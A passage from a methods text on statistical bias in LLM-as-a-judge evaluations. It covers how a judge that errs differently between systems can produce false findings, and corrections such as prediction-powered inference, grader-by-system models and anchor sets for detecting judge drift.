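log odds(Y > r) = βx − (θᵣ + dx) = (β − d)x − θᵣ.

The two quantities appear only as a difference, so the grades determine β − d but not β or d separately. In the running example, this difference is 0.4. B may be more harmful by 0.4 and the judge equally strict with both systems, or the systems may be equally harmful and the judge too strict with B by 0.4. B may also be more harmful by 0.8 and the judge too lenient with it by 0.4. All three cases produce the same distribution of grades.

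The linear model has the same problem:

difference in mean judge grade = true difference in mean grade + difference in the judge's average error.

More flexible models do not separate judge error from a real difference between the systems either. If the judge moves each threshold by a different amount dᵣ, the category-specific model estimates βᵣ − dᵣ at each threshold. Likewise, a dispersion effect could come from the system or from a judge who uses the extreme grades more often for one system.

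Adding a second judge gives a second difference, β − d₂, but d₂ is also unknown. If one judge grades B 0.4 higher than A and another grades it 0.1 higher, at least one of them treats the systems unequally, but we cannot tell from the grades which. Even if the judges agree, they may share an error.

When the judge's errors differ between systems, larger samples increase the type I error rate. Suppose the systems are equally harmful but the judge's thresholds are 0.1 too low for B, which raises B's mean grade by only 0.08. The table shows how often a t-test on independent grades finds a significant difference.

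| Outputs per system | False findings of a difference in harm |
|---|---|
| 100 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 43% |
| 2,300 | 78% |
| 5,000 | 98% |

Anthropic's automated audits use about 2,300 sessions per model, but a large sample doesn't correct systematic judge errors. In *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) argue that when leaderboard judges err systematically, more comparisons only narrow the confidence interval around a biased estimate.

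### A comparison with the wrong sign

Questions with known answers make a judge's errors visible. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two LLM judges mark answers from two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, as correct or incorrect. If θ is a model's true accuracy, the judge marks a share

p = (1 − q₀) + Jθ

of its answers as correct. Here q₀ is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects, q₁ is the share of right answers that it accepts, and J = q₀ + q₁ − 1. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts have nothing to do with the truth. If q₀ or J differs between two models, their scores can differ even when their accuracy does not.

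In biology, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but it scored 12.7 points lower than Qwen when Mistral Large was the judge and 11.5 points lower when Gemma 4 31B was. Both 95% intervals excluded zero. Both judges were much worse at marking Gemma 3's answers than Qwen's. With Mistral Large, J was 0.09 for Gemma 3 and 0.38 for Qwen, and with Gemma 4 it was 0.18 and 0.53. In mathematics, the true difference was only 0.3 points, but Gemma 3 scored significantly lower with both judges, by about 4 points.

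The biology case shows that such reversals happen with ordinary judges and without anyone designing the bias. Fiedler picked it to illustrate a failure, so it is not evidence of how common the reversals are.

### Why high agreement does not prevent false positives

Researchers usually defend a judge by reporting its agreement with human raters. Arawjo tested this defence by simulating judges with known errors. The errors varied by judge and included a constant bias, a different bias for each group, slight noise, occasional large mistakes by a mostly accurate judge, avoiding or overusing the ends of the scale, and rewarding a feature such as length. The largest bias was 0.30 standard deviations, about a third of a grade point on the simulated scale from 1 to 5.

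On that scale, false positives were most frequent when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers conventionally call "almost perfect". The agreement measures included quadratic-weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The false positive rate returned to 5% only when agreement exceeded 0.99. For continuous scores, the rate rose steadily with the correlation between judge and human. For yes-or-no verdicts, higher agreement lowered the rate, but it was still about 37% at a kappa of 0.81.

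A simple calculation explains the pattern. Suppose that human grades have the same mean and a standard deviation of 1 for both systems, and that the judge places A's outputs 0.15 too low and B's 0.15 too high. It also makes random errors. With 100 outputs from each system, a t-test on the judge's grades gives these results:

| Standard deviation of the random errors | Weighted kappa | False positives |
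|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 56% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 48% |
| 1 | 0.66 | 32% |
| 2 | 0.33 | 16% |

Kappa depends mainly on the random errors, because the bias adds only 0.15², or 0.0225, to the average squared disagreement. The false positives come from the bias, which random errors make harder to detect. A judge with the same bias but smaller random errors would therefore produce more false positives.

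On a scale of whole grades, the type I error rate falls again near perfect agreement because of rounding. If a judge shifts an output from 3.0 to 3.3 and makes hardly any random error, the grade rounds back to 3 and the bias disappears. On a seven-point scale, where half a point is a smaller part of the spread, the rate peaked when agreement was between 0.92 and 0.95.

Simulated judges without bias kept the type I error rate at 5% at every level of agreement. The error that matters here is the difference between the judge's average errors for the two systems, which an overall agreement figure does not measure. Checking this difference directly requires many human grades. With 30 per system and judge errors with a standard deviation of 0.6, the estimated difference has a standard error of 0.15, so even a bias of 0.3 would often fail to reach significance.

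### Four essay topics

Arawjo also tested the usual defence on 860 real essays by US students who were learning English. The essays covered four topics, and the mean grades from trained human raters were nearly equal across topics, from 3.06 to 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 5. The differences were not significant (p = 0.47).

Six LLM judges from six providers graded every essay, and Arawjo averaged their scores. To check this panel, Arawjo drew 30 essays at random from each topic and compared the panel's scores with the human ones. Weighted kappa was 0.66, conventionally called "substantial agreement". A Kruskal–Wallis test, which compares the ranks of several groups, gave p = 0.00019 on the raw judge scores, and three of the six pairs of topics differed significantly after a correction for multiple tests. The panel's averaged scores were still 0.15 points higher than the human raters' on one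 topic and 0.06 points lower on another.

With prediction-powered inference, which corrects judge scores using the human-graded subset, the p-value was 0.31. Arawjo then repeated the analysis with 300 random draws of the human-graded essays. The corrected test was significant in 15 draws (5%). The raw test was falsely significant in all 300, because the judges' scores did not depend on the draw. The median kappa remained reassuring, at 0.63.

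The 5% is not an exact type I error rate, because Arawjo chose these topics for their very close human grades and all 300 draws reused the same essays. Using only the 30 human grades per topic would also have guarded against false positives. Arawjo counted a finding as publishable only if both the overall test and a pairwise test were significant, and the corrected and human-only analyses each met that standard in 3.7% of draws. The benefit of correcting the judge's grades instead of discarding them is greater power.

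Differential error can also hide a real effect. In a synthetic example, Arawjo gave a new prompt a true advantage of 1.5 points on a 25-point rubric, but the judge favoured longer replies and the new prompt made replies shorter. The difference in raw scores was −0.08 points. In one random draw, correction with 15 human grades per prompt gave an estimate of 1.43 (95% interval 0.53 to 2.32). Over 60 draws, the corrected estimate averaged 1.46, and the correction changed the verdict in about 63% of them.

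### Prediction-powered inference step by step

Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference in 2023. Suppose the judge grades 1,000 outputs from each of two equally harmful systems, and people grade a random 100 of those from each system.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's mean, 900 outputs without human grades | 1.56 | 1.92 |
| Judge's mean, 100 outputs with human grades | 1.60 | 1.89 |
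| Human mean, the same 100 outputs | 1.58 | 1.55 |
| Judge's average error on those 100 | 0.02 | 0.34 |
| Corrected mean | 1.54 | 1.58 |

For each system, the evaluator estimates the judge's average error from the outputs that the judge and people both graded, then subtracts it from the judge's mean grade for the other outputs. This correction reduces the difference between the systems from 0.36 grade points to 0.04. Because people graded a random subset, the judge's expected error is the same in that subset as in the rest, and the corrected mean is unbiased however poor the judge is. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves this for yes-or-no grades.

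The standard error has to include the uncertainty in the correction. For each system,

variance = (variance of judge's grades)/900 + (variance of judge's errors)/100.

If the judge's grades have standard deviations of 1.0 for A and 1.2 for B, and its errors have a standard deviation of 0.6 for both, the standard error of the difference is 0.10 and the 95% interval runs from −0.16 to 0.24. An evaluator who subtracted the average errors but treated all 1,000 corrected grades as human grades would report a standard error of 0.05, half the correct value.

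A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge a weight λ:

corrected mean = human mean + λ × (judge's mean on the other outputs − judge's mean on the human-graded outputs).

A weight of 1 gives the calculation in the table, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. The best weight depends on how closely the judge's grades follow the human ones. If the human grades have a standard deviation of 1, the best weight is 0.74 for A and 0.65 for B, and the standard error of the difference falls to 0.085, whereas human grades alone would give 0.14. With only 15 to 50 human grades, the estimated weight is unreliable and can give a worse result than human grades alone. Arawjo therefore combines this estimate with a second one from resampling and adds the weight's uncertainty to the standard error.

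The gain in precision has a simple formula. Let N be the number of outputs from a system, N_lab the number with human grades, and ρ the correlation between judge and human. The corrected analysis is then about as precise as one based on

N_eff = N_lab / [1 − ρ²(1 − N_lab/N)]

human grades. For system A, ρ is 0.82, so the 100 human grades and 900 judge grades are worth about 253 human grades. Agreement with humans therefore matters after all, but for precision and not as a reason to skip the correction. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human grades per system and a ρ² of at least 0.4, and advises against using a judge whose ρ² is below 0.2.

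N_eff cannot exceed N_lab/(1 − ρ²), however many judge grades are used. If ρ² is 0.4, this limit is 1.67 times the number of human grades. The gain may be negligible for difficult texts. The adjusted judge scores in Lyu and Thompson's study explained at most 8.5% of the variance in workers' ratings, so adding judge grades to 30 human grades would be equivalent to having at most 33 human grades.

When both systems answer the same prompts, each prompt gives a difference between the two systems' grades, and ρ has to be the correlation between the judge's differences and the human's. This can be much lower than the correlation between the grades themselves, because a judge may recognise which prompts tend to produce harmful answers without recognising which system handled a given prompt better.

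### Limits of the correction

Arawjo built corrected versions of nine common tests, including the t-test, Welch's test and several rank tests, and checked them on simulated and real judge scores. Each row of the next table covers all nine tests.

| Data and choice of outputs for human grading | Average false positives, raw | Average false positives, corrected | Worst scenario, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
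| Simulated judges, random choice | 15–17% | 4–5% | 10–13% |
| Simulated judges, non-random choice | 15–17% | 5–6% | 18–59% |
| Real judges, random choice | 57–97% | 4–6% | 8–13% |

The worst scenarios under random choice are close to what chance would produce among so many simulations. The raw rates for real judges are higher than an evaluator would usually see, because Arawjo deliberately assigned a different judge to each group. An evaluator who uses one judge for both systems would normally get lower rates.

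The second row of the table matters most for safety work. Because severe outputs are rare, an evaluator might have people review only the transcripts that the judge flagged. The reviewers would then see the judge's false alarms but none of the harmful outputs it missed, and the correction would make the system look too safe. Sampling flagged transcripts more heavily can be sound if the evaluator knows each transcript's probability of selection and weights it accordingly, but Arawjo's toolkit does not yet support such stratified designs. The correction would also be too small if the evaluator used the human-graded outputs to improve the judge's prompt, because the judge would then fit those outputs better than the rest.

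Even a random sample can miss rare errors. If a judge errs on 2% of outputs, a random sample of 30 will contain no errors in about 55% of evaluations, and the correction will then treat the judge as perfect. As a stopgap, Arawjo suggests adding two invented items per system to the human-graded set, one that the judge grades one level too high and one that it grades one level too low. The simulations included only a few scenarios with most grades at one end of the scale, so they provide the least evidence about the kind of data that safety evaluations produce.

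The toolkit has no validated version for ordinal regression, mixed models or repeated runs. Earlier software for prediction-powered inference covers some regression coefficients, so a correction for the proportional odds model is possible in principle, but an analyst would have to build and test it. The linear model has a practical advantage here because a mean grade is an average over outputs, and the correction is simplest and best tested for averages.

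The correction also needs human grades from every system in the comparison. Fiedler examined a cheaper method, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which solves the earlier formula for θ:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / J.

An evaluator can estimate q₀ and J once and use them for every system only if the judge's error rates are the same for all of them. In the biology comparison the error rates differed, and dividing by a small J magnified the mismatch. The estimates moved further from the truth, from −12.7 to −33.0 points with Mistral Large and from −11.5 to −21.8 with Gemma 4.

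PPI++, with separate human labels for each model, got the sign right but estimated 13 to 15 points when the true value was 4.8. Three of its four intervals excluded 4.8. With a judge this poor, PPI++ relies almost entirely on the labelled answers. The four estimates were close to one another, so one unrepresentative set of labels may explain all of them.

All these methods treat human grades as correct. If the human raters also mistake bluntness for harm, the corrected difference will contain their error.

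### Grader-by-system terms

A regression can include the judge's bias as a parameter. In *Skewed Score*, Dubois and colleagues analyse human and judge grades together in a cumulative model:

latent score = β₀ + effect of the grader + effect of the system + effect of this grader on this system.

The last term is an interaction between grader and system. If the human grader rates B higher than A by β and the judge rates it higher by β − d, the interaction estimates d. A term for the grader alone would capture only strictness that applies equally to both systems.

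In a simulated example, a human expert and two LLM judges graded answers from two LLMs. Each judge came from the same model family as one of the LLMs. The judges tended to favour their own family, although the credible intervals (the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals) partly overlapped. Without the human grades, the data would have shown that the judges disagreed about the LLMs but not which judge was biased.

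An evaluator who uses this model needs to choose the right quantity to report. The overall system effect averages over all graders, so biased judges influence it. The model also has both main effects and a parameter for every combination of grader and system, and the data alone cannot determine how much of a difference belongs to each. That depends on the analyst's prior distributions, which describe what values are plausible before seeing the data. The difference between the systems for the human grader does not have this problem.

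Priors cannot replace human grades. Suppose an analyst has only judge grades and gives β and the judge's bias independent standard normal priors. If the judge's grades show a difference of 0.66 in log odds, as in the worked example with systems A and B, the model splits it equally between the systems and the judge's bias. The 95% interval for β runs from about −1.1 to 1.7, and more judge grades will not narrow it.

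The interaction model also saves less human work than prediction-powered inference. Because the model estimates a separate difference between the systems for the judge, the judge's grades add almost nothing to the estimate of the human difference, apart from helping to locate the thresholds. To gain precision from the judge's grades, the model would need either a term for each output's quality, shared by the human and judge grades, or a prior that keeps the interaction small. Such a prior assumes that differential error is small.

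### Severity and affinity

Psychometric models try to separate a judge's habits from the quality of the systems, without using human grades. Katoch and colleagues use the many-facet Rasch model, which *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* fitted to ratings of summaries. They use θ for the ability of a system instead of the quality of a summary, and another term for the difficulty of each prompt. The term for the judge's severity prevents a system from ranking higher just because a lenient judge graded it.

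However, each judge has a single severity value for all systems. If a judge is stricter with system B by d, the formula contains θ_B − d, so the error lowers B's estimated ability. According to *Rating the Raters*, analysts in the Rasch tradition require the data to fit the model instead of changing the model to fit the data. A judge who treats one system unusually would then appear as a misfit, but only by comparison with the other judges, so an error they all share would produce no misfit.

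For pairwise comparisons, in which a judge picks the better of two replies, Katoch and colleagues add terms for the judge's affinity with each system:

log odds(A wins) = θ_A − θ_B + γ + λ_A − λ_B.

Here γ is the judge's preference for the reply in the first position, and λ is how much the judge favours a system regardless of quality. They fitted a version of this model to GPT-4's judgements and single-reply scores on MT-Bench, a benchmark of chat questions.

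| Term | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for the first position | −0.165 | −0.253 to +0.076 |
| Preference for longer replies | 0.163 | 0.058 to 0.268 |
| Affinity with the judge's own model family | 0.411 | Not given |
| Standard deviation of the position preference across judges | 0.337 | Not given |

An affinity of 0.411 would give a system from the judge's own family a 60% chance of beating an equally good rival. The evidence for this figure is weak. With a single judge, the results depend only on the sum of a system's ability (θ) and the judge's affinity for it (λ), so they can't distinguish favouritism from higher ability. If GPT-4 supplied all the judgements, the split between ability and affinity must have come from the ridge penalty that Katoch and colleagues used, which pulls estimates towards zero. Their correction also raised the estimated abilities of models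 from the judge's provider, although removing favouritism should by itself lower them. The printed interval for the position estimate includes zero and is not centred on the estimate, perhaps because a minus sign is missing.

The model's ranking differed from an uncorrected one on about 10% of pairs. This shows how much the correction matters, but not that the corrected ranking is more accurate. Katoch and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet validated such corrected abilities at scale.

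Correcting for length or model family also requires knowing which features cause the bias. A reply that gives detailed instructions for harm may be both longer and more harmful, so a correction for length could remove part of a real difference. In biology, the judge Gemma 4 underrated Gemma 3, which family affinity would not have predicted.

*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) corrects pairwise judges for many groups of answers at once, including groups nobody named in advance. Its guarantee covers only groups whose errors show up in the method's numerical representation of the answers.

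| Method | Human data | Assumption that identifies the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Linear or cumulative model of judge grades | None | The judge's average error is the same for both systems |
| Rogan–Gladen estimator with shared error rates | Labels for outputs of one system | The judge's error rates are the same for both systems |
| Prediction-powered inference | Grades for a random sample from each system | The human grades are the right standard |
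| Grader-by-system terms | Grades for comparable outputs from both systems | Human graders are equally strict with both systems, and all graders share the same threshold spacing |
| Severity terms | None, if the judges' assignments overlap | Each judge is equally strict with both systems |
| Affinity and length terms | None | The bias comes only from the listed features, and the model can separate their effects from true quality |

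### Judges that change between evaluations

When an evaluator compares a new system's grades with those from an earlier evaluation, the judge may have changed between the two. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes having the current judge regrade a fixed set of human-graded outputs, called anchors, at regular intervals. Because the anchors never change, only a change in the judge can alter its average error on them. The method detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the system under evaluation. When the judge received a stricter prompt, the method identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs.

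The method also controls for repeated checking. On the same anchor data, the common industry practice of running a test at the 5% level after every new score gave a false alarm in 75% of the runs where nothing had changed.

Anchors cannot reveal judge error that differs between an old system and a new one. If the new system writes in a style that an unchanged judge mistakes for harm, its grades get worse while the anchors' grades stay the same, and the judge's error is counted as a change in the system. To detect this error, people have to grade some of the new system's outputs.
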